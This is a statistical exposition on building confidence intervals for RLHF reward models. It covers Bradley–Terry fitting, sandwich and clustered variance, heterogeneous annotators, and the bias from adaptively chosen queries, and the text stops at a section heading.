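# Confidence intervals for reward models when preference queries are adaptive, annotators differ and the model is wrong

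## What a confidence interval for a reward model claims

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a response, given a prompt. Developers of large language models fit these functions to human choices. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the fitting procedure finds scores that make the recorded choices probable. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards behaviour that people recognise as good but cannot write down as a formula. A confidence interval for a reward model is a range around one of its estimates, together with a claim about how often ranges built the same way contain the true value. That claim depends on how the choices were produced, and labelling campaigns seldom produce them the way the usual formula assumes.

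### From choices to scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the pipeline that most later work assumes. Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers on which the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A reward model can also be used at answering time, without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N candidate answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both methods tend to favor answers that the reward model scores too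 highly, which is one reason to want to know how far each score can be trusted.

Some notation will serve throughout. At step t of a campaign an annotator jₜ receives a query qₜ = (x, y₁, y₂), that is, one prompt and two responses, and returns a label Yₜ, equal to 1 for a choice of y₁ and 0 for a choice of y₂. The history Hₜ₋₁ holds all queries, annotators and labels up to step t−1. The Bradley–Terry model, which nearly all reward modelling uses, says that

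P(Yₜ = 1) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the reward contrast between the two responses. The first response has a 50% chance of being chosen when the contrast is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

To get from here to statistics one needs a form for r. The simplest is linear: r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the text (4,096 of them for a model such as LLaMA 7B) and θ is a list of weights to estimate. Write zₜ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) for the feature difference. The Bradley–Terry probability becomes σ(θᵀzₜ), and the log-likelihood of the labels is

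ℓ(θ) = Σₜ [Yₜ log σ(θᵀzₜ) + (1 − Yₜ) log(1 − σ(θᵀzₜ))].

This is ordinary logistic regression of Yₜ on zₜ, without an intercept. The score of one label is the derivative of its log-likelihood, (Yₜ − σ(θᵀzₜ))zₜ, which is the prediction error times the feature difference. The estimate θ̂ is the value of θ at which the scores sum to zero. Developers usually train the whole network and not just the last layer, so the linear model is an idealisation, but it has the simplest theory.

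The likelihood depends only on feature differences, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. A single score of 1.4 therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0. More generally, if some direction v in feature space satisfies vᵀzₜ = 0 for every query in the campaign, the labels carry no information about the component of θ along v.

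### Target, coverage and the standard interval

The target of an interval is the population quantity that the analyst wants it to contain, such as the true contrast Δ between two particular responses. Coverage is the share of repetitions of the whole procedure, including data collection, in which the interval contains the target. A 95% interval is supposed to have coverage of 0.95. This figure describes the procedure, since the interval from any one campaign either contains Δ or misses it. If different early labels would have led to different later queries, the imagined repetitions have to include those other paths.

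For a pair with feature difference z, the standard interval is

θ̂ᵀz ± 1.96 × √(zᵀ Î⁻¹ z), with Î = Σₜ p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)zₜzₜᵀ and p̂ₜ = σ(θ̂ᵀzₜ).

The matrix Î measures the information in the labels, and the square root is the standard error. The 1.96 comes from large-sample theory, which holds under conditions that the next section describes.

The smallest example has one pair of responses and 400 independent labels, of which 240 (60%) favour y₁. The estimated contrast is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The information is 400 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 96, so the standard error is 1/√96 = 0.102 and the interval runs from 0.205 to 0.606. Applying σ to both ends gives an interval for the win probability, from 55.1% to 64.7%. Four times as many labels would halve the width.

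Checking coverage requires knowing the true reward, so in practice it is done by simulation. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, ran such a check for a model that estimates a linear reward jointly with each annotator's reliability. With 200 simulated labels, their nominal 95% intervals covered the true reward between 91.7% and 94.3% of the time, depending on the test point; with 600 labels, coverage was between 94.9% and 95.3%. The simulation drew its labels independently from the same kind of model that the method then fitted, so it tests the formula only when the model's assumptions hold.

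Many of the bounds called confidence bounds in machine learning carry a weaker claim than this. Most reward models produce only a point estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, covers methods that also give bounds, typically of the form r ± βu. In the common ensemble version, u is the spread among several scoring heads trained side by side, and β is a scaling factor. This construction does not tie the bounds to 95% coverage or any other level. *RewardUQ* instead evaluates them against held-out human choices, for example by checking whether the preferred response has the higher reward interval when the two intervals do not overlap. Model size and the choice of starting network affected the results most. The spread among networks trained on the same labels is not a standard error, and it can be small even when the networks all make the same mistake.

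### What one might want an interval for

The parameter θ is the textbook target, but it is rarely interesting because nobody can interpret a single coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional text representation. Contrasts and win probabilities are more natural targets, and an interval for one converts into an interval for the other, as in the example above. A ranking is harder because it involves many contrasts at once. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and 45 separate intervals with 95% coverage will miss 2.25 targets on average, so an analyst who wants the whole order to be right needs wider intervals. Another target is the value of a policy, which here means a language model viewed as a rule for producing responses. Its value is the average reward of its responses over some distribution of prompts, and comparisons identify this only relative to another policy. In the linear model, the difference in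 value is θᵀz, where z is the difference between the two policies' average features, so the same formula applies once those averages are known.

The most direct use of a confidence interval is to judge whether two responses differ in reward. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings, then had two small language models, zephyr-7b-beta and dolly-v2-7b, answer the same 805 prompts. They recorded a win or a loss only if the interval for the difference in scores excluded zero, and a tie otherwise. On a request for a film review, the two answers scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so they tied. On a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, zephyr won by 1.445 to −0.101, with an interval from 0.384 to 2.708. With ties counted as half a win, zephyr's win rate over all prompts was 50.373%, equivalent to six more wins than losses.

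These widths wrongly add the variances of the two scores, on the assumption that the scores are independent because the responses came from different language models. Both scores use the same estimate θ̂, so their errors are correlated. If two responses have identical features, their contrast is exactly zero with no uncertainty, but the sum of variances is twice the variance of one score. The correct variance comes from the feature difference z, as in the standard interval above. Two answers to one prompt probably have similar features, in which case the published intervals are too wide and some of the reported ties should have been decisions. The bounds on win probability in *RewardUQ* also err toward being too wide. They compare the upper bound for one response with the lower bound for the other, which gives an interval at least as wide as one for the contrast built from the same standard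 errors.

A system can also use intervals to choose more cautiously among candidate answers, by returning the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. A response with an uncertain score then needs a very high estimate to be chosen. Liu and colleagues tried this with up to 128 candidates per prompt and graded the selected answers with a second, separately trained reward model rather than with human judges. Using the lower bound raised the grade in 17 of 20 comparisons across several versions of best-of-N. For the plain version the gain was modest, between 0.7% and 2.2%, and was reported without error bars. The width of an interval for a single score also depends on where the feature map places its zero, which comparisons cannot determine, so the cautious choice can depend on it too. Bounding the difference between each candidate's score and that of one fixed reference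 response at least makes this dependence explicit.

Finally, an interval can guide the choice of queries. By the formula for Î, a query adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information, so a query is informative when its responses differ a lot in features but the outcome is close to even. A common rule is to query the pair whose contrast is currently most uncertain, and some versions choose the annotator the same way. This saves labels, but it makes the query at step t depend on Hₜ₋₁, which the standard interval does not account for.

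### Four assumptions and how campaigns break them

The standard interval assumes that the queries were fixed before labeling began, the labels are independent, all annotators share one reward function, and the fitted model is correct.

In large campaigns, queries are rarely fixed in advance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered its early data. Annotators chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. After a first round, the team used a reward model trained on that round's labels to select the replies shown to annotators. In the final five weeks, it retrained the models roughly every week and had annotators chat with the new ones. Of 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, 74,000 came from these later stages, where earlier labels had shaped the responses. Even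 the first round's queries were not fixed in advance, because each chosen reply became part of the next prompt. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same weekly schedule in Meta's work on Llama 2.

Comparisons from a single task may not be independent. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses, then split every ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but some of them determine others, since anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. The team found the comparisons "very correlated within each labeling task", and a reward model that treated them as separate data points overfitted in a single pass over the data. Processing each ranking as one unit stopped the overfitting, but a standard error that counts all 36 comparisons as independent would still be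 too small. Suppose the 400 labels in the earlier example came from 40 people who each answered ten times and gave the same answer every time. With only 40 independent observations, the standard error rises from 0.102 to 0.323, and the interval, now from −0.227 to 1.038, no longer excludes a tie.

Annotators may not share a reward function. Bai and colleagues largely let their annotators decide what "helpful" meant, and the annotators agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even among labellers who understood the task in much the same way. But agreement rates cannot separate real differences in taste from the noise in the Bradley–Terry model. If every pair had a win probability of 0.84, two annotators with identical reward functions would agree just 73% of the time, which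 is about the rate that Ouyang and colleagues measured among their contractors (72.6%). Where tastes do differ, the interval describes something else. The 240 wins in 400 could come from a population in which half the annotators choose y₁ 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, in which case 0.405 is not the contrast for any annotator.

Data cleaning can break the last assumption. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly an annotator preferred the chosen reply, and the team dropped all comparisons with the weakest strength and treated the rest as binary choices. Suppose an annotator perceives the true difference in reward plus logistic noise, which is one way to derive the Bradley–Terry model, and reports a weak preference whenever the sum lies within 0.5 of zero. Take three responses with true rewards 0, 1.5 and 3. In the labels that remain after cleaning, the log-odds are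 1.81 for each neighbouring pair and 3.45 for the outer pair. Under Bradley–Terry, any reward function that fits the neighbouring pairs gives 3.63 for the outer pair, so no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities. The model is then misspecified however flexible the network is. People's preferences may also violate the model without any cleaning. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert notes that preferences drift during labelling, shift with the framing of the question and can form cycles, which no scoring function can represent.

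The Bradley–Terry form can still predict choices well on average. Bai and colleagues compared choices in held-out data with the logistic curve and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed it very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmfulness data were slightly underconfident. However, this check pools all pairs with a similar estimated contrast, so errors in opposite directions within a group cancel. Accuracy on average therefore does not ensure that an interval for a particular contrast is reliable.

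These failures also occur together. In the Anthropic campaign, queries depended on earlier labels, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, each of them interpreted the criterion alone, and the labels were filtered. In their survey, Liu and colleagues identify this combination as the main difficulty of inference for reward models, because guarantees have to account for dependence and misspecification at once, while comparisons may be adaptive and annotators may differ. They write that developing methods that stay valid under these complications "remains largely open".

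## From 1952: intervals when queries are fixed in advance

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on round-robin tournaments. In such a tournament the schedule is fixed before the first game, so no result can change who plays whom. A labelling campaign has the same property if all the queries, and the annotators who will answer them, are chosen before the first label arrives. The standard interval has a proof in that setting. It is also the easiest setting in which to see how a false model or correlated labels affect the interval, because the queries don't depend on the labels.

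### Where the standard interval comes from

Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is correct with true parameter θ*, and write S(θ) = Σₜ (Yₜ − σ(θᵀzₜ))zₜ for the sum of the scores. The estimate θ̂ solves S(θ̂) = 0. When θ̂ is close to θ*, a first-order expansion gives

0 = S(θ̂) ≈ S(θ*) − I(θ̂ − θ*), where I = Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ)zₜzₜᵀ and pₜ = σ(θ*ᵀzₜ).

The matrix I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around θ*. Rearranging gives θ̂ − θ* ≈ I⁻¹S(θ*), so the estimate's error is approximately a constant matrix times the noise in the scores.

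Because the queries are fixed, each zₜ is a constant and only the labels are random. Each Yₜ − pₜ has mean zero and variance pₜ(1 − pₜ), and different labels are independent. The variance of S(θ*) is therefore Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ)zₜzₜᵀ, which is I again. By the central limit theorem S(θ*) is approximately normal, provided that no single query contributes much of the total. Hence

θ̂ − θ* is approximately N(0, I⁻¹ I I⁻¹) = N(0, I⁻¹).

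The standard interval uses the matrix Î, which is I with θ̂ in place of θ*. The middle I in this formula measures noise and the outer two measure curvature. The noise and curvature terms cancel only because the model is correct and the labels are independent.

The argument works only if the information grows in every direction while the number of parameters stays fixed. Otto Dykstra proved the normal limit in 1960 for a fixed list of items, each with its own score, as the number of comparisons in every pair grows; *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the history. A finite estimate must also exist. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that one exists exactly when, however the items are split into two groups, each group has an item that beat one in the other. If an item wins all its comparisons, this condition fails and the item's estimated score goes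 to infinity.

The linear reward model has the same problem whenever some θ predicts every label correctly. With 4,096 features, this happens for any set of up to 4,096 labels whose feature differences are linearly independent. Developers can keep the estimate finite by adding a penalty or stopping training early, but both pull the estimate toward its starting point, and the standard interval doesn't account for that shift.

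### How the comparison graph governs precision

When the task is to rank a list of items, we can draw the plan as a network, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that are compared. The line between items i and j has weight mᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), where mᵢⱼ is the number of times the two are compared. These weights determine the information matrix, and an analogy with electricity makes its inverse easy to compute. If each line is a wire whose conductance equals its weight, the variance of the estimated contrast between two items is the effective resistance between them, which is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network.

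With 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C, all with win probabilities near 0.5, each wire has conductance 100 × 0.25 = 25 and resistance 0.04. Resistances in series add, so the contrast between A and C has variance 0.08 and standard error 0.283, even without any direct comparisons of the two. Another 100 comparisons, made directly between A and C, add a wire of resistance 0.04 in parallel, which lowers the variance to 0.0267 and the standard error to 0.163.

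An interval for a single score needs a zero point, and its width depends on which the analyst chooses. In the chain without direct A–C comparisons, A's score has standard error 0.2 if B is the zero point, 0.283 if C is, and 0.149 if the three scores sum to zero. The difference between A's and C's scores has standard error 0.283 in all three cases.

Dykstra's proof assumes that the list of items stays fixed while the number of comparisons grows. In practice the list often grows with the data, which adds parameters, and maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong value, as in a well-known example by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved that maximum likelihood avoids this problem in the Bradley–Terry model if every pair is compared the same fixed number of times and the spread of true merits does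 not grow too fast. Even if each pair is compared only once, a longer list gives every item more opponents, so each score is still estimated from a growing number of comparisons.

Comparing every pair is impractical for long lists, since 10,000 items form about 50 million pairs. Yan, Yang and Xu (2012), in *Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, extended the result to plans that skip some pairs, and later papers allowed far fewer comparisons. Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, tabulate these results. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a 2020 theorem covers plans that compare a share n^(−1/10) of all pairs, about 40% for 10,000 items, and a 2023 theorem goes down to a share of 1/n. That is close to the minimum for plans that pick pairs at random, which need a share of about (log n)/n to keep the comparison graph connected, or some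 46,000 comparisons for 10,000 items.

Han, Tang and Xu also let some items appear more often than others, and they prove that the usual interval reaches its nominal coverage as the number of items n grows. For item i the variance is 1/Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), summed over the item's own opponents, so 100 even comparisons give a standard error of 0.2. The paper's printed interval has the wrong sign in an exponent; the half-width should be 1.96 times the square root of this variance. For balanced plans that include a share p of all pairs, the theorem requires (log n)⁸/(np) to tend to zero. But (log n)⁸ exceeds n from n = 4 up to about n = 200 billion, so an analyst cannot use this condition to judge whether a particular campaign is large enough.

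In September 2026 Fang and colleagues still listed a general theory for uneven comparison graphs as a fundamental open problem. Three of them supplied much of it within weeks, for plans fixed in advance. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error of an estimated contrast, up to constants, by

√(R log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

Here R is the effective resistance between the two items. The spectral gap λ₂ measures how well connected the whole graph is, and it is small when few comparisons link one large part of the list to the rest. The term with R is ordinary sampling noise. The term with λ₂ bounds the remainder of the first-order expansion, and a normal interval is trustworthy only if the noise dominates that remainder. It does if λ₂²R grows faster than (log n)⁴. The theorem covers a pair chosen in advance, so it does not cover an interval for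 whichever two items rank highest in the results.

The same paper contains a comparison plan under which the interval can fail even though the model is correct and the labels are independent. Two items are never compared with each other, but each is compared L times with each of the n − 2 other items. If the two items have true scores of log 2 and −log 2 and the rest have scores of 0, the estimated difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3/√((n − 2)L) and a bias of 3/(4L). Adding more items reduces the standard error but does not change the bias. With L = 100 and 1,600 other items, the standard error and bias both equal 0.0075, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true difference about 83% of the time. With 6,400 other items, the bias is two standard errors and coverage drops to about 48%.

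### Why a reward model is not a longer list

Fang and colleagues count 160,000 comparisons and 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. These counts are consistent with each response appearing in only one comparison, which would make the comparison graph 160,000 separate pairs. If so, a model with a separate, unconstrained score for every response would estimate an infinite difference between each winner and its loser, and could not estimate the difference between responses from different pairs.

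With a shared reward function, the comparison graph need not be connected, because a label on one pair is evidence about θ and therefore about every other pair. Instead, the direction of interest z must be a linear combination of the queried feature differences zₜ; otherwise the labels do not determine θᵀz. When this condition holds, the variance zᵀI⁻¹z takes the place of the effective resistance.

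The theorems on growing lists therefore do not settle the matter for reward models, where the relevant number is that of features rather than responses. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) cites a 1988 theorem by Stephen Portnoy that guarantees a normal limit when the square of the number of parameters is small relative to the number of observations. For 4,096 features the square is 16.8 million, roughly a hundred times the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the standard interval could still work at that size, though this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

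Yan studies a model that combines one score per item with a few shared coefficients, such as a home-team advantage. An advantage for the response an annotator sees first would be another shared coefficient. The estimates of the shared coefficients have a bias that does not vanish relative to their standard errors, so their intervals need a bias correction, while intervals for the item scores do not. In Yan's simulations, when the fitted model left out the shared coefficient, the error in the item scores did not shrink, even with many items.

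A linear reward function can be wrong in more ways than a list of scores. A list of scores for n items has n − 1 free contrasts to match n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities, and it fails when no set of scores fits all of those probabilities. A linear reward function fails in those cases too, and it can also fail because its features omit something that annotators care about, an error that more data does not correct.

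### What a wrong model estimates

Peter Huber worked out in 1967 how maximum likelihood behaves when no parameter value is true. White developed the theory further in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, which appeared in Econometrica (1982). Suppose that the campaign draws its queries independently from a distribution Q, without regard to the labels, and let π(q) be the true probability that the annotator who receives query q chooses the first response. As labels accumulate, θ̂ converges to the value θ° at which the average score is zero:

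E[(π(q) − σ(θ°ᵀz))z] = 0, with the average taken over Q.

This θ° is the best-fitting parameter, the value that brings the fitted probabilities closest to the true ones. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected loss in log-likelihood relative to the truth), averaged over Q. In a review of White's later monograph, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the more modest goal as convergence to the best approximation to the truth, rather than to the truth itself.

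The expansion from the correct model still works around θ°. Let H = Σₜ σₜ(1 − σₜ)zₜzₜᵀ be the curvature, with σₜ = σ(θ°ᵀzₜ), and let J be the variance of the sum of the scores. The two matrices no longer have to agree, so they do not cancel, and

θ̂ − θ° is approximately N(0, H⁻¹ J H⁻¹).

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because H⁻¹ appears on both sides of J. For independent labels, the estimate of J is Ĵ = Σₜ (Yₜ − p̂ₜ)²zₜzₜᵀ, which uses the observed prediction errors instead of the variance the model predicts. The estimate of H is still Î. The interval for a contrast becomes θ̂ᵀz ± 1.96 × √(zᵀÎ⁻¹ĴÎ⁻¹z).

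The correction is often small. The expected difference between J and H is Σₜ (πₜ − σₜ)(1 − 2σₜ)zₜzₜᵀ, where πₜ is the true probability for query t. A query changes the width only if the model's probability σₜ differs from both πₜ and 1/2, because otherwise its term in the sum is zero.

For an example where it does matter, suppose the only feature is the number of facts in a response. Half the queries pair responses that differ by one fact, and half pair responses that differ by three. Annotators prefer the response with more facts but do not care how many more it has, so the true contrast is 1.5 in both cases. The best-fitting linear model gives 0.64 per fact, so it predicts contrasts of 0.64 and 1.92. The sandwich standard error is 12% larger than the usual one. A nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error would cover the best-fitting parameter about 92% of the time.

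If the list of queries is fixed rather than drawn at random, the sandwich interval is slightly too wide, because it counts the gap between πₜ and σₜ as noise even though that gap is the same in every repetition. In the example with facts, the excess is under 2%.

David Freedman criticizes the method in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012), pointing out that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich is unlikely to help much. The example suggests that it may not help much with a bad model either, because a reader who wants the true contrast of 1.5 still gets an interval around 0.64, only 12% wider.

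### The query mix sets the target

The equation for θ° contains an average over Q, so changing a campaign's queries can change what the campaign estimates. For example, suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and the annotators form three equally large groups. The first group gives (A, B, C) rewards of (4, 2, 0), the second (0, 4, 2) and the third (2, 0, 4). Each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly. A new annotator, drawn at random from the population, answers each query, so the labels are independent.

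When the query is A against B, the contrasts in the three groups are 2, −4 and 2, so A wins with probability 0.593, the average of σ(2), σ(−4) and σ(2). By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.593, which makes a cycle that no scores can reproduce.

If the plan queries all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting contrasts are all 0 by symmetry. Suppose the plan contains only A–B and B–C, perhaps because someone assumed the third comparison would be redundant. The model then fits both pairs perfectly with contrasts of log(0.593/0.407) = 0.377, and adding them gives A a lead of 0.754 over C. It therefore predicts that A beats C with probability 0.68, but C actually beats A. The table shows the target for other plans, which split the remaining queries evenly between A–B and B–C.

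| Share of queries that compare A with C | Best-fitting lead of A over C |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.754 |
| 10% | 0.404 |
| 33.3% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.149 |
| 100% | −0.377 |

Collecting more labels narrows the interval without correcting the error, which makes the error more convincing. With 10,000 labels on each of A–B and B–C, the interval for A's lead over C runs from about 0.70 to 0.81. Its width is right for its target, but anyone who uses it to predict how A would fare against C will be wrong.

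The sandwich interval does not reveal the problem either, because it coincides with the standard interval under both query plans. Under equal querying, every fitted probability is 0.5 in the limit, so every squared prediction error is 0.25 whatever the label. When the plan contains only A–B and B–C, the model fits both pairs exactly. One of White's tests for misspecification compares H with J, but the two do not differ under either plan. The counts would still reveal the problem under equal querying, since with 400 labels per pair each expected share lies about 3.7 standard errors from one half. They cannot do so with only A–B and B–C in the data, because detecting a cycle requires comparisons that close a loop. A dataset in which each response appears once has no loops, so any evidence against the model has to come from patterns across prompts.

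The sandwich estimator corrects the interval's width, but the mix of queries still determines what the interval estimates. An analyst can at least choose that target openly by specifying an evaluation distribution over queries and either sampling from it or reweighting to it. This doesn't settle whether any single contrast is a suitable target for a population this divided.

### Correlated labels

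In general the variance of the sum of the scores is J = Σₜ Σₛ E[sₜsₛᵀ], where sₜ is the score of label t at θ°, measured from its mean, and the double sum runs over all pairs of labels. Under independence only the terms with t = s survive. If the labels fall into G groups, or clusters, with dependence inside each group and none between groups, the terms within groups survive as well. The estimate becomes

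Ĵ = Σₖ ŜₖŜₖᵀ, where Ŝₖ is the sum of the estimated scores in cluster k.

The rest of the sandwich and θ̂ stay the same. The obvious cluster in a labelling campaign is the annotator. An annotator who unusually favours long answers will depart from the fitted model in the same direction on many queries, so their errors add up instead of cancelling.

If each annotator supplies m labels and any two of that annotator's scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The true standard error is then 1.86 times the one that assumes independence, so the standard interval extends only 1.06 true standard errors to either side, and its coverage is about 71% instead of 95%. Even 0.05 is a small correlation. In the A/B/C population, two separate answers by the same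 annotator to the A–B question have a correlation of 0.69.

Because of the design effect, a labeling budget can be better spent on recruiting more annotators than on collecting more labels from each. Suppose 200 annotators give 50 labels each, with ρ = 0.05. Their 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. Asking the same people for 500 labels each raises this to about 3,850 but takes 100,000 labels. Recruiting 200 more people to give 50 labels each raises it to about 5,800 with only 20,000 labels. However many labels one annotator gives, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ = 20 independent ones.

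The ρ in this formula is specific to each contrast. If annotators agree about accuracy but disagree about length, a contrast between an accurate and an inaccurate response has a smaller design effect than one between a long and a short response. Because ρ is a correlation between scores, it can be hard to see in the raw labels. If the interface shuffles the left and right positions, an annotator's choices of "left" may look like independent coin flips. But swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both the prediction error and the feature difference, so the score, which is their product, doesn't change and the correlation remains.

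Clustering by annotator treats the annotators as a sample from a larger population. If the target covered only the annotators who took part, in fixed proportions, their stable differences in taste would not be sampling error, and the clustered interval would be too wide.

Labels can also be clustered by prompt, since several annotators may label the same pair, or several pairs may share a response, as when Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. If a wrong model understates the appeal of one response, every label on that response tends to favor it more than the model predicts, which adds to the correlation. Labels can then be correlated through both the annotator and the prompt, and neither grouping contains the other. Two-way clustering computes Ĵ once with annotators as clusters and once with prompts as clusters, then adds the two. It subtracts a third version, whose clusters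 are the labels that share both an annotator and a prompt, because the sum counts pairs of those labels twice.

Putting all the labels in one cluster, to allow for correlation between any of them, makes Ĵ exactly zero, because the estimated scores sum to zero by the definition of θ̂. This can happen by accident. Suppose an analyst enters the 400 labels on one pair as a single row, "240 wins, 160 losses", and requests robust standard errors. The standard interval is the same as for 400 separate rows, but an uncorrected sandwich treats the row as one cluster and returns a standard error of zero.

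### Too few annotators

A milder version of the same failure affects any campaign with few clusters. The G cluster totals must sum to zero, so on average they are smaller in magnitude than the true errors they replace, and a variance estimate from only a few of them is noisy. For G equal clusters, the usual remedy is to multiply Ĵ by G/(G − 1) and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.09 for 20 clusters and 2.78 for five.

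Clusters of unequal size make an interval less reliable than the number of clusters suggests. Suppose that four of 40 annotators supply 20% of the labels each and the other 36 share the rest. If differences between annotators dominate the noise, those four almost entirely determine the result. The right multiplier is then close to 3.18, the value for four clusters. An analyst who counts 40 clusters and uses 2.02 gets an interval that is much too narrow. Real campaigns also tend to get most of their labels from a small group. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors in total, and about 20 people supplied most of the data that Bai and colleagues collected.

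R-bloggers' *More Sandwiches, Anyone?* (2018) relays Beth Tipton's summary that the ordinary clustered variance does not do so well even with as many as 100 clusters. Tipton developed small-sample corrections with James Pustejovsky. Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely using an adjustment by Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey, which computes the degrees of freedom from the actual design, so a few dominant clusters lower the number. Default software settings have not always corrected for small samples. Hardin, in *Small-sample adjustments to the sandwich estimate of variance*, takes up a complaint that the statistics package Stata computed p-values for clustered data from the normal distribution, although the method's proven properties are only asymptotic.

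These corrections are still limited by the information the annotators supplied. With 40 annotators, the matrix Ĵ has rank at most 39, while a reward model may have 4,096 features. An analyst can still use Ĵ to estimate the variance of one contrast chosen in advance, but not to estimate how the errors of thousands of contrasts vary together, which ranking many responses would require. Two-way clustering needs many annotators and many prompts, and in small samples the subtraction it uses can produce a negative variance estimate.

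Clustering also requires different clusters to be independent. Shared instructions do not violate this requirement if they are part of the process that the target describes, but annotators who discuss hard cases form a single cluster. If one annotator's labels determine which queries the next annotator receives, the cluster totals are no longer independent, and the argument for the clustered variance fails.

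## From 1982: why adaptive queries break the standard interval

An adaptive campaign can invalidate the standard interval even when nothing else is wrong. To isolate the effect of adaptivity, suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that all annotators share one reward function, and that the history Hₜ₋₁ affects a label only through the choice of query qₜ. Given Hₜ₋₁ and qₜ, the first response then wins with probability pₜ = σ(θ*ᵀzₜ). The campaign differs from a fixed plan only in that it may use Hₜ₋₁ to choose qₜ.

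### A bias small enough to count

Suppose a campaign queries a pair of equally good responses, A and B, and queries it a second time only if A wins the first. Half of all such campaigns stop after A loses, with an observed win rate of 0 for A. A quarter record two wins, for a rate of 1, and a quarter record a win and then a loss, for a rate of 0.5. The average observed win rate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5.

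Each label is still a fair coin flip. A campaign collects 1.5 labels on average and 0.75 wins, which is exactly half. The bias appears when each campaign divides its own wins by its own number of labels: an unlucky first label stands uncorrected, while a lucky one gets a second label that may offset it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula. Write p̂ for the observed win rate and N for the number of labels. The number of wins, p̂N, has expectation p × E[N], and rearranging gives

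E[p̂] − p = −Cov(p̂, N)/E[N].

In the example the covariance is 0.1875 and E[N] is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125.

Most of this literature is about bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose one of several options ("arms"), observe a noisy reward, and shift their choices toward the arms that have done well. In a labelling campaign, an arm could be a response that annotators compare with a fixed reference response, and the reward would be a win or a loss. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under natural conditions on how the algorithm chooses, each arm's observed mean reward is on average lower than its true mean. Shin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with three arms whose true means were 1, 2 and 3. After 200 draws, the observed mean of every arm, averaged over 10,000 runs, was below its true mean.

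But Shin and colleagues also call the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners, because its result applies only when the arm and the stopping time are fixed in advance. If a campaign keeps querying an even pair until the first response wins, that response's observed win rate averages 0.693, although its true rate is 0.5. Reporting whichever response scored highest also pushes the estimate up. With ten equally good responses and independent estimates with standard errors of 0.1, the highest score is too high by 0.154 on average. For one algorithm that adapts its sampling, its stopping time and its choice of winner, Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias of the winner's average is positive. An analyst therefore can't assume that adaptive data understate how good the best response is.

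### Centred scores, random information

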